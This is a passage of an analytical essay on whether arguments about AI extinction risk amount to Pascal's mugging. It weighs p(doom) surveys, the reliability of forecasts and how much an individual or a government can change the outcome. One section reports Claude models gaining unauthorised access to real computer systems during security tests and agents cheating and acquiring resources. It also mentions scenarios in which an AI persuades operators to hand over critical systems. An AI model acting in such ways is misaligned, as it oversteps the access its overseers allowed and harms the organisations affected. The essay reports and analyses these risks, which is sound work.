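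People who publicly warn about AI often give higher figures. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists more than 95 percent for Yudkowsky, more than 80 percent for the researcher Dan Hendrycks, 50 percent for Karnofsky, 20 percent for Bengio, and 10 to 20 percent for Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks. It notes that some mean extinction and others permanent disempowerment, and that many give no deadline.

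*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the original wording of two estimates, neither of which was specifically for human extinction. Bengio's 20 percent, from 2023, was for AI turning out "catastrophic". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave 10 to 25 percent for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization".

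Hubinger's figure, by contrast, is for extinction. CBS News (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* that he published it after a colleague resigned over similar concerns. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, published the same week, Chivers (2026) quoted the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Like Fermi's "remote possibility", "meaningful risk" could mean almost any probability.

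The people in AI safety who gave Brennan answers between 10 and 99 percent were also talking about extinction. Brennan interviewed them informally, for a magazine article, so their answers show what numbers people in the field give but not how common each one is. On the other side, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun thinks that the probability is effectively zero, according to Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*

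### How people reach low numbers

In *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, Brennan gives a figure as low as 1 percent, partly because of groupthink among insiders. Brennan also points out that AI has done best at writing software, which is what AI researchers know most about, and expects the physical world to be much harder. But Brennan doesn't go below 1 percent, being unwilling to dismiss the people building a technology altogether when they say it might kill everyone. Some forecasters in the 2022 tournament made a more specific point about the physical world. Millions of people live in very remote places, and an AI that had already taken control would have little reason to make the effort to hunt them down. That is a reason to think extinction is less likely than takeover, but it doesn't affect how likely takeover is.

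Others multiply. In an online discussion of these estimates, a sceptical commenter put the existential risk from AI at perhaps 1 in 10,000. When challenged, the commenter listed five things that would all have to happen, giving each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

- Somebody builds AI with general human-level ability: 95 percent.
- People build powerful AI agents before it becomes trivially easy to give them the right goals: 65 percent.
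- Some very powerful agents end up with the wrong goals: 20 percent.
- Those agents are capable of taking over: 50 percent.
- No well-behaved AI stops them: 15 percent.

0.95 × 0.65 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.0093, or about 0.9 percent

None of these numbers is outlandish, and the commenter argued that fairly modest optimism at each step produces a low total. But the total is sensitive to the estimates used. Someone who is undecided about the last three steps and puts each at 50 percent gets 7.7 percent.

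The chain also ends at 0.9 percent, about 93 times the commenter's own estimate of 1 in 10,000. The commenter reached that lower figure by applying two general rules. The first was that anything resembling the thinking of a doomsday cult probably is that kind of thinking, and so probably isn't based on a rational look at the evidence. (The commenter moved in circles where many people believed in the danger, and took this as a reason to distrust arguments that seemed convincing.) The second was that detailed predictions about the distant future have a bad record.

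Suppose you accept the chain's estimate of 0.93 percent but are 99 percent sure that the whole line of reasoning is worthless, and you assume there is no danger if it is. Your estimate would then be 1 percent of 0.93 percent, or about 1 in 10,800. If you were only 90 percent sure, it would be about 1 in 1,080.

The commenter openly brings implausibility into the estimate at this point, through two rules about the kind of claim this is rather than about AI, the subject of the five steps. Such rules are a respectable source for a prior, because many groups have announced the end of the world and all of them have been wrong. But the commenter concedes that "AI will take over" is not a very detailed prediction, so most of the hundredfold cut has to come from the rule about doomsday cults. The commenter may also be counting the same doubt twice, first giving takeover only 50 percent partly because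 the stories about how it would happen seemed sketchy, then cutting the total again because stories of this kind tend to be wrong. Another participant replied that nobody could find out whether a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere by discussing people's biases.

Even so, the commenter did not conclude that work on AI safety was a Pascal's mugging, and was unsure whether it was worth funding.

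Yudkowsky's complaint about one-sided chains applies to the five steps. He made it after somebody multiplied four probabilities to estimate that cryonics had about a 5 percent chance of working. Yudkowsky answered that anyone who wanted a higher number could list things that might go right. For instance, if the company storing the frozen patients failed, another might take them over before they thawed. He added that Fermi could have made his 10 percent estimate far lower by including steps such as persuading the military to pay attention.

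The chain's obvious omission is that many companies are building AI. If the commenter's 20 percent is the chance that one developer's agents end up with the wrong goals, the chance that this happens to at least one of five independent developers is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67 percent. That raises the whole chain to 3.1 percent. This figure is too high if the developers all use similar methods, because they would then tend to succeed or fail together, and the adjustment doesn't apply if the commenter already meant the whole industry. But a chain that doesn't specify whether it covers one developer or the whole industry can be off by a factor of three even if everyone agrees about the technology.

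### Who answers, and what they take the question to be

Survey results can be heavily skewed when people choose whether to take part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event answered a version of the AI Impacts question. Their median answer before the event began was between 40 and 60 percent, compared with 5 percent for the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. Slightly different wording and the considerable progress in AI between the two surveys may explain part of the gap, but people who choose to attend an event about extinction are also not typical.

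The AI Impacts survey has a milder form of this problem, since only 15 percent of the researchers it contacted took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* points to AI Impacts' links with effective altruism, a movement that has come to treat AI as a leading threat to humanity. AI Impacts' reply is fairly convincing. Its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95 percent of those who answered any question finished the survey. Researchers who had given little or no thought to the effects of superhuman AI also had the same median answer as everyone else, 5 percent.

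That last fact removes the worst suspicion about the survey, but it also weakens the result. If people who can barely remember thinking about the subject give the same median as the whole group, the 5 percent may not reflect much expertise. Field found that many AI experts were highly skilled in machine learning but knew little about the central ideas of AI safety. The people who know those ideas best, however, often took up AI safety because they were already worried about the danger. In the 2022 tournament, 42 percent of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, which may explain part of the gap between the two groups' forecasts.

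How people are asked can affect the estimate more than who is asked. In a separate experiment connected with the tournament, members of the public estimated an extinction risk at about 5 percent when they answered in percentages. Others first saw examples of unlikely events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was nearly a million times lower. The public's estimate would therefore be far above or far below Lewis's cut-off, depending on which version they answered.

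AI Impacts doubts that its respondents were confused in this way. A researcher who meant one in a million but felt obliged to enter a whole number would have put 0 or 1, not 5. And the respondents who had thought most about the subject gave similar or slightly higher figures. Both points are reasonable, but nobody has yet repeated the lightning experiment on AI researchers.

The similarity of the medians is not strong evidence that they are right, either. A reader of the tournament's report noticed that the organisers had given participants seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, four of them exactly 5 percent. The AI experts' median for 2100 was 3 percent. If each new group starts from the last group's answer, a dozen surveys could agree without providing much more information than the first.

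## Whether the probability estimates are too unreliable to use

If surveys can agree without being independent, a critic may doubt that the estimates measure anything. The no-grounds version of the Pascal charge starts from that doubt. It objects that, without meaningful estimates, the argument for taking AI risk seriously depends only on how much is at stake. This objection doesn't assume that the risk is tiny.

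The blogger Sebastian Benthall makes this complaint in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (2026), using a formula from risk analysis that multiplies the hazard by the exposure (what could be lost) and by the vulnerability of what is exposed. With AI, the exposure is every human life until the sun burns out. The hazard is just "AI", which he considers too vague a word for the purpose, and multiplying an enormous number by an undefined one doesn't give an answer.

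### Three ways to defend a number

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor ask what you would do if they announced an 80 percent chance that aliens will land within ten years. You would ask for their evidence, which they think people have forgotten to do with AI. They don't mind academics or companies making such forecasts, but they object to governments using them, because a state that restricts what people may do owes them reasons. For example, if it bans the open release of AI models, the people who would have benefited deserve a better explanation than a forecaster's 10 percent estimate of the risk.

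Narayanan and Kapoor see three ways to defend a probability to a sceptic. The first is to count past cases. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20 percent depending on which earlier drivers it counts, which is good enough for insurance. Choosing the past cases is harder in politics. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock pointed out that Greece leaving the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. For AI, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as the past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

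Another way to estimate the probability is to deduce it from a theory. Asteroid impacts are the best real example, because astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin farming. The nearest equivalent for AI is an estimate of how much computation a machine would need to match a human brain. Even a perfect estimate would not show whether people could control the machine.

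The remaining way to estimate the probability is personal judgment. The forecasters in the 2022 tournament wrote down their reasons, which Narayanan and Kapoor found to be speculation that anybody might produce. For example, the forecasters suggested that an AI might persuade the operators of critical systems to hand them over, cool the planet because computers run better in the cold, or look for resources in space and leave us alone. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that training in forecasting doesn't help much when there is so little evidence.

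A reader of the essay raised the further problem that it is unclear what "if nothing more is done" means in the definition of the baseline risk. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids without including any human attempt to deflect one, but human activity can't be left out of the risk from AI, because people build the AI and companies make their products more controllable simply because customers want that. Two forecasters who agreed about everything else could therefore give different numbers because one assumed more ordinary safety work than the other.

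### F, G and a hundred million forecasts

A good track record gives people little reason to trust a forecaster's unexplained estimate of extinction risk. Predicting elections correctly wouldn't make a forecaster believable about aliens, and no one would survive to score a correct forecast of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor add a statistical argument that track records can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers.

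A thought experiment compares two forecasters, F and G, on a large number of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F knows each true probability and reports it. G knows it too but never reports less than 1 percent, so she reports a one-in-a-million danger as 1 percent.

There are two common ways to score them. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. F does better on both, but only just, because her forecasts differ from G's for only one event in a hundred, and then by less than 0.01. If ε is G's minimum of 0.01, F's average advantage is of the order of:

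- ε² = 0.0001 under the logarithmic score
- ε³ = 0.000001 under the Brier score

The score varies by chance by about 0.3 on a single event, and by about 0.3/√N on the average of N events. For that variation to be clearly smaller than F's advantage, N has to be on the order of 1/ε⁴ (a hundred million) under the logarithmic score, or 1/ε⁶ (a trillion) under the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare risks.

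This is too pessimistic. F and G forecast different sets of events in the example, so nearly all the noise comes from differences in luck between the two sets. If they answered the same questions, their scores would be identical on 99 percent of them and most of the noise would disappear. About 100,000 questions would then be enough under either rule, and only the thousand or so with true probabilities below 1 percent would matter. A simpler check is to count how many of the events G rates at 1 percent actually happen. If none of 300 does, she is probably exaggerating, because that would happen only about 5 percent of the time if her forecasts were accurate (0.99^300).

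A long enough record can show whether somebody overestimates the probability of rare events in general, but not whether a person who is good at forecasting floods or coups is also good at forecasting extinction by AI. This is the reference-class problem again, and Narayanan and Kapoor's case on it is strong even without the trillion forecasts.

### Their passage on Pascal's wager

Narayanan and Kapoor then ask why it matters if policymakers think the risk is 1 percent when it is really 0.01 percent, since both sound low. They answer that some people multiply these numbers by the value of everyone who might ever live, which makes preventing extinction everyone's top priority at all times. This reasoning reminds them of Pascal's wager, and they say it has "taken a powerful hold" of the AI safety community.

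That is a fair criticism of the stakes argument, but their next point doesn't depend on future generations. They say a 1 percent risk to the billions of people alive today would be enough to justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development, so it matters a great deal that no method supports the 1 percent estimate.

This second argument has little to do with Pascal. Like Gowers's sum, it counts only people alive today, so it stops working once the probability is small enough. But nobody can say with much confidence how large the probability is.

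### What ignorance permits

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) calls the existential-risk thesis a speculative hypothesis rather than "a demonstrated probability". But nobody can demonstrate the probability of something that happens at most once. If a probability must be demonstrated before anyone can use it, that rules out one in a million as well as 10 percent.

Several readers raised a similar point with Narayanan and Kapoor, whose essay advises governments not to restrict AI development and says restrictions would probably increase existential risk. One reader asked how they could know that if the risk is impossible to estimate. The essay also mentions Lina Khan, then the head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that this is about a thousand times too high for an optimist. Their remark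 implies a fairly precise limit for optimism, around 0.015 percent or 1 in 6,700, even though they think nobody can measure this probability.

They answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. That seems right as a principle about who owes the public an explanation, but it isn't evidence of how large the risk is.

Ignorance doesn't justify a high number either. If being unable to rule something out were enough to give it a 1 percent chance, somebody could invent 101 mutually exclusive ways for the world to end, and their probabilities would add up to more than 100 percent. People who say the risk is 10 percent need positive reasons to think AI is dangerous.

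One reader, who thought the risk was low, responded to the essay's alien example with a different one. If we had very reliable news that aliens would arrive in 20 years but knew nothing else about them, we would have no reference class and little theory, yet nobody would conclude that we needn't worry. The reader thought a reasonable way to influence the aliens' values would be worth half a percent of America's GDP. This is a good comparison for people who already expect superintelligent AI to arrive, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts that.

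### Are the estimates inflated?

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment in AI safety circles, and many forecasters have ties to effective altruism. They add that under logarithmic scoring, anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty, so an uncertain forecaster should report the high end of her range.

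That last claim is slightly wrong. A footnote in the essay gives the better version, that she should report the average. If she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or 0.01 percent, she should say 0.505 percent. Given what she knows, that is the right number to use in a decision, even though it may look inflated next to 0.01 percent.

The point about who becomes a forecaster or a safety researcher is better. It is a good reason to lower the estimates somewhat, but we can't tell from it how far to lower them. To get from "probably too high" to "negligible", Narayanan and Kapoor would need to estimate the bias, and they have argued that the evidence for such an estimate doesn't exist. They also leave out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, partly because they find those reasons less persuasive, but mainly because of the burden of proof again, since people use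 high estimates, not low ones, to argue for restrictions.

### A forecaster's defence

A product manager at Metaculus replied to the essay that everyone makes forecasts about AI, including people who call the risk "negligible", and that numbers make it easier to see where they disagree. In the manager's example, a sceptic puts the risk of extinction at one in a million and a worrier puts it at 10 percent. They find an event that would raise both estimates, an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic, who gives such an attack a 1 percent chance, would go up to one in a thousand. The worrier, who gives it an 80 percent chance, would go up to 10.2 percent.

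But the sceptic's numbers can't all be right. A 1 percent chance of the attack, multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction after it, is one in 100,000, which is already ten times the sceptic's original total. This mistake supports the manager's case, because nobody could have caught it if the sceptic had only said "negligible".

The manager also cites the war in Ukraine. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus users gave a 34 percent chance that Russia would invade before 2023. By 11 February 2022 their estimate had risen to 70 percent, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February. This is an impressive result, but it doesn't show that forecasters can predict extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasting works in geopolitics, and they accept forecasts of AI milestones too.

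### What Narayanan and Kapoor have said since

Since 2024 the two have concentrated on their own picture of the future. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet. In a follow-up that September, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) advise policymakers to build resilience, the ability to respond to unforeseen harms, instead of relying on "the false comfort of prediction". They argue that AI does harm when people deploy it, not when they develop it, which leaves many chances to intervene.

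This is sensible advice for harms that a society can recover from, but extinction isn't one of them. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject "fast takeoff" scenarios, in which AI rapidly becomes far more capable than people, and therefore see no need to plan further ahead, but rejecting a scenario is also a prediction. *ai is not normal technology* objects to how they infer that AI is continuous with past technologies from the observation that impacts arrive gradually. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog, disputes their view that AI progress has strict speed limits.

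In 2024 they accepted that past technologies could provide qualitative insights, but denied that the industrial revolution is evidence about whether we would lose control of a superintelligence. If they were right, it also gives us no reason to think we would keep control.

### A die with three hidden faces

Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks experts should give more than a probability. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, imagines a die of which you have seen only three faces. One has a star and two are blank. He asks three questions about the next roll:

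- How strongly does the evidence support a star? At least one face in six has one, so the answer is 1/6. He calls this Belief.
- How far does the evidence leave a star possible? Two faces are certainly blank, so the answer is 4/6. He calls this Plausibility.
- How probable is a star? One of the three faces you have seen has one, so a reasonable guess is 1/3.

Lohn would have experts divide their confidence about AI in the same way, into certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance. The three parts add up to 1, and the probability is C / (C + N). An expert who says 25 percent might then mean either of these:

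| | Catastrophe | No catastrophe | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who knows the odds | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25 percent |
| Expert who knows almost nothing | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 25 percent |

The distinction between Belief and Plausibility helps to separate AI risk from Pascal's mugging. Pascal has plenty of evidence against magical powers from the Seventh Dimension, so both the Belief and the Plausibility of the mugger's story are close to zero. A critic who says that nobody has grounds for assigning a probability to extinction by AI is describing low Belief with a lot of ignorance, which makes Plausibility high. Lohn notes that high Plausibility figures might lead governments to act more aggressively.

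The scheme is flawed because its formula gives the second expert an alarming 25 percent when she has almost no evidence, and gives 0/0 for an expert with no evidence at all. Combining experts' estimates is also awkward. Suppose two experts, working independently, are 15 and 20 percent certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of their confidence is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32 percent. If the rest is certainty that there will be no catastrophe, it is 3 or 4 percent, depending on which of two standard rules is used. Lohn admits that the rules can give strange results and that experts would still be trying to "quantify the unknowable". He advises policymakers who ask experts for a probability to also ask how strong the evidence is on each side.

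### Karnofsky's adjustment

Holden Karnofsky instead treated unreliable estimates as noisy measurements. You start with a prior based on how much good similar projects usually do, and the less reliable a new estimate is, the less you move away from that prior.

Suppose that charitable projects do 10 units of good per $1,000 on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10. One project comes with a careful estimate of 40 and a typical error of 10. Another comes with a speculative estimate of 1,000 and a typical error of 1,000. If the spread and the errors follow bell curves, the weight on each estimate is the square of the prior's spread divided by the sum of that square and the square of the error:

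- Careful: the weight is 100 / (100 + 100) = 0.5, so the adjusted value is 10 + 0.5 × 30 = 25.
- Speculative: the weight is 100 / (100 + 1,000,000), or about 0.0001, so the adjusted value is 10 + 0.0001 × 990, or about 10.1.

The careful project has the higher adjusted value, although its original estimate was 25 times lower. If the speculator claims a million units, with a typical error of a million, the adjusted value drops even closer to 10. Somebody who reasons this way can refuse Pascal's mugger however much he offers, as long as the typical error grows with the size of the offer.

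This let Karnofsky reject charities that relied on the size of the payoff without rejecting all work on existential risk. In the example, if detailed evidence cut the speculative project's typical error from 1,000 to 50, its adjusted value would rise to about 48 and exceed the careful one's. He also stressed that his prior was about how good one action is compared with others. It did not imply that extinction, or any other particular event, was extremely unlikely.

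You could adjust p(doom) the same way, by pulling somebody's 10 percent towards a prior. But that requires a prior for extinction by AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor object that no past cases supply one. The method works better for the question Karnofsky was asking, because there are many past charities to compare a new one with. He has since put the risk from AI at 50 percent, so his caution about speculative estimates evidently didn't require a low one.

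### What AI systems have done so far

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that little evidence could change anyone's mind about the risk. More evidence is available now, because AI companies publish assessments of their own models and outsiders review them.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) examines whether its models could cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. It mostly expresses likelihood in words such as "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" and "very unlikely" rather than in numbers. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Readers can't tell from the word "low" how large the risk is, and they need to know that if it could kill them.

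METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

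This is real evidence that last summer's models were not about to kill everyone. It is much weaker evidence about later models, because it relies on the models' limited ability, which is the reason for reassurance most likely to disappear with progress. A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also found that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research, which could speed up progress. Anthropic says one limitation of its assessment is that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they get bigger.

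Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four accidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases and missed one of the four. It later searched about 481 million and found nothing else as serious.

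These incidents show that a capable model can do real damage without anyone intending it, and that its developer may not notice for months. They don't show that Claude wanted to harm anybody, since it had been told the targets weren't real, and breaking into a computer system is a long way from killing everyone. They are probably weak evidence about extinction. Suppose such incidents are 90 percent likely in a world heading for an AI catastrophe and 60 percent likely in a world that isn't. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which would raise an estimate of 10 percent to about 14 percent, and an estimate of one in a million to 1.5 in a million.

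People's reactions to this year's incidents fit that pattern. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) lists agents cheating, acquiring resources and breaking into other companies among the year's main developments. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, takes the incidents seriously too, but thinks that calling the agents "rogue" treats software as a person and hides the important issues. Techdirt published the article under the tag "Pascal's-AI-wager".

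The good behaviour of current models doesn't settle how likely extinction is either. Evan Hubinger, who put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, thinks most current language models are "pretty well aligned". In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025, writing as evhub) says he is still very worried about future ones. His estimate is a forecast about systems nobody has observed yet.

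Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about how little anyone can measure. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for testing whether AI systems might try to seize control, and that training may only have taught models to do well on the existing tests. She thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. But she concludes that companies should slow down as needed to manage the danger, and that they and outside investigators should publish far more of their evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to justify a high estimate before a government acts on it. Cotra's demand for evidence also applies to low estimates, including those companies give for their own models.

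## The chance that one person or one government makes a difference

Suppose AI companies published all the evidence Cotra asks for, and it pointed to a 50 percent chance that AI kills everyone. A critic could accept that figure and still say that someone changing careers because of it was falling for a Pascal's mugging. The critic would only have to believe that the career change would almost certainly make no difference.

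In Thornley's story of God's coin, the stranger has a one-in-a-bajillion chance of being able to rig a toss that decides the fate of 10 bajillion people. Half the time the coin would have landed on heaven anyway, so the sum is:

1/2 × (1 / 1 bajillion) × 10 bajillion = 5 people sent to heaven instead of hell

The baseline risk affects the result, since the answer would be 10 people if hell were certain, but it doesn't make the stranger any more believable.

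One reader said he might just pay, because experience would be a poor guide in a situation that strange. But the story also works without God. If an asteroid had a 50 percent chance of hitting the Earth and the stranger offered to deflect it in exchange for your wallet, the stranger would still be a mugger.

The reply "it isn't Pascalian, because the risk is 10 percent" therefore depends on an unstated premise that whoever is supposed to act has a reasonable chance of reducing the risk. Thornley thinks this premise is safe enough to leave unstated when the argument is about the world or the US government, but much too doubtful when the argument is about one person.

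A high risk of an AI disaster doesn't imply that more work would be likely to prevent one, even if the whole world did the work. Robert Wiblin ended his 2015 post on AI safety and Pascal's mugging with four possibilities. The problem might not be real, it might be fairly easy to solve, it might be a close call that depends on how hard people work and when they start, or it might be almost impossible. More work prevents a disaster only if it is a close call. Someone whose p(doom) is 50 percent, but who thinks people could prevent only 1 percentage point of that, has less reason to act than someone whose p(doom) is 5 percent and who thinks all of it is preventable.

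### What a government could do

Governments can pay for safety research, regulate the companies that build AI, and negotiate with other governments. It would be surprising if none of this could affect the risk, though it is hard to say by how much.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, consider a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They expect it to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. In other words, if you imagine a thousand worlds that fit what we know about ours, the package would have to prevent a catastrophe in one of them. They then apply the method that American agencies use for road safety and pollution:

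- At least five in nine people would die in such a catastrophe, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
- At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the whole benefit comes only after ten years and is discounted at 7 percent a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

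The package is therefore worth its cost even counting only the benefits to people in the United States. If it lowered the risk by less than about 1 in 1,600, though, it would cost more than it was worth, and the government should not spend the money. Because the argument fails below that threshold, it isn't a Pascal's mugging.

The weakest part is the assumed 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley call it a low bar that their measures plausibly clear, but acknowledge that they don't have room for the detail a full defence would need. Very little of the package is for AI. They allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, while most of the money goes to pandemics. By the same method, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. To justify the spending, someone who puts the risk from AI over the decade at 10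 percent has to believe that the money would remove one part in 6,500 of that risk. If they put the risk at 1 in 10,000 instead, they have to believe that the money would remove about 15 percent of it, and they could reasonably reject that.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to unreliable numbers is strongest when governments use those numbers to restrict people's freedom. Funding research doesn't restrict anyone, and governments routinely do it without knowing how likely the research is to succeed.

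Shulman and Thornley reject the stakes argument as a basis for public policy. A government that followed it might build sealed underground colonies, with residents trained to restart civilisation, and cut pensions and medical care to pay for them, all for a tiny reduction in risk. Voters would not accept this. It would be fair to accuse such a government of falling for a Pascal's mugging, but not one that used the road-safety method and was prepared to find that a measure wasn't worth the money.

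### One career

Thornley argues briefly that individuals can make a difference. He says you are at most about four degrees of separation from presidents and the heads of AI companies, so you can influence someone who influences someone who influences them, and your chances are "way higher than 1 in a bajillion." That is surely true, but it would also be true if your chances were one in a trillion. Everybody else is about as close to the president as you are, and he can't follow everyone's advice.

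Wiblin gave actual numbers in 2015, as an example of what somebody working on AI safety might believe:

- There is a 10 percent chance that humanity creates a superintelligence within 100 years.
- There is a 30 percent chance that people can solve the safety problem if they work on it harder and earlier.
- Five suitable people who start now and work on it for the rest of their careers contribute 1 percent of that 30 percent.

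0.1 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.0003, or 0.03 percent for the team

That is 0.006 percent each, or about 1 in 17,000. Wiblin pointed out that the calculation doesn't include the value of the future. He thought it "completely reasonable" for critics to find the numbers far too optimistic, but he wanted them to argue about the numbers instead of saying "Pascal's mugging".

A sceptic today would probably question the 30 percent before the 10 percent chance of superintelligence within a century, which looks low after the past decade's progress. The 30 percent is more doubtful because the calculation works only if it is the chance that people would solve the problem with extra effort but fail without it, and that failure would be a catastrophe.

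The 1 percent, the team's share of the solution, is the least certain figure of all, and nobody has measured it. Wiblin checked it by noting that five more people would have increased the world's effort by 20 percent, which implies that only about 25 people were then working on the problem. A later forum post, *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, assumes a workforce of 350, which five more people would increase by 1.4 percent. If the team's share shrinks in proportion, each member has a chance of about 1 in 230,000. If the share were one in a million, each member's chance in the original calculation would be about 1 in 170 million.

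Wiblin was once much less optimistic. In an earlier post, *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either*, he guessed that a talented person who devoted their life to averting a global catastrophe would be 10 to 100 times less likely to succeed than a campaign volunteer would be to swing a US presidential election. The table compares these estimates with the chance of casting the deciding vote, using a rule of thumb from *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*.

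| Action | Chance of deciding the outcome |
|---|---|
| Voting in an election with 10 million voters | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| Volunteering for a US presidential campaign | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| A life spent averting global catastrophe (Wiblin's earlier guess) | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 1 million |
| A career in AI safety (Wiblin's 2015 example) | about 1 in 17,000 |

The 2015 figure is at least 60 and possibly 60,000 times as high as the earlier guess. The two aren't strictly comparable, because one is for AI alone and illustrates what somebody might believe, but the gap shows how little the evidence constrains such estimates. A commenter under *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* suggested that small probabilities are Pascalian only when they lack solid support and could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude. By this standard, the voter's 1 in 10 million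 is less Pascalian than the safety researcher's 1 in 17,000, because there have been many elections to build a model from.

Voting has other justifications. One reader who disliked the comparison said that democracy works only if most people vote, so every voter helps to maintain it, even those who don't change the result. Somebody else answered that the size of a majority affects what politicians do, so each vote has a small effect even when it isn't decisive. Benefits like these are harder to find in a failed attempt to prevent extinction.

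Wiblin's comparison with medicine has a similar weakness. He likened AI safety to a search for a malaria cure, in which one extra researcher has a small chance of speeding up the discovery. But a treatment that arrives a month early saves the people who would have died that month. Medical researchers also find out fairly often whether their work has helped, while someone could spend a career on AI safety without ever knowing.

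One commenter estimated that a person working on AI safety reduces the risk by perhaps 50 in a million, or 1 in 20,000, and called spending a whole career on that Pascalian. The same commenter didn't mind voting, which takes about an hour, or working on nuclear policy as one of several projects. Another participant replied that nobody would call it Pascalian to enter a lottery with a 1 in 20,000 chance of winning if the tickets were worth more than they cost. "Pascalian" does seem to be the wrong word for those odds. But people give up ambitions such as playing the piano at better odds, and it is reasonable not to spend decades of work on a 1 in 20,000 chance.

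### Ten thousand small contributions

Suppose that 10,000 people working on AI safety could together lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. On average, each of them lowers it by one in a million. If they all decide that this is too little to bother with, the risk stays a percentage point higher, which means an expected 80 million more deaths among people alive today. So if each person rejects their own contribution as too small, together they give up an effort that is well worth making.

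Wiblin made the same point about thresholds in his post on elections. If people followed a rule against long shots, one person might have to avoid a project that a group of 100 should go ahead with, merely because the group's chance is about 100 times as high.

Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, shows another problem with ignoring your own small effect on the risk. Suppose the risk from AI is 5 percent, you ignore any difference smaller than 2 percentage points, and you can give to one of three charities:

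- A malaria charity saves two lives and leaves the risk at 5 percent.
- An AI safety charity saves nobody now but cuts the risk to 3 percent.
- A mixed charity saves one life and cuts the risk to 4 percent.

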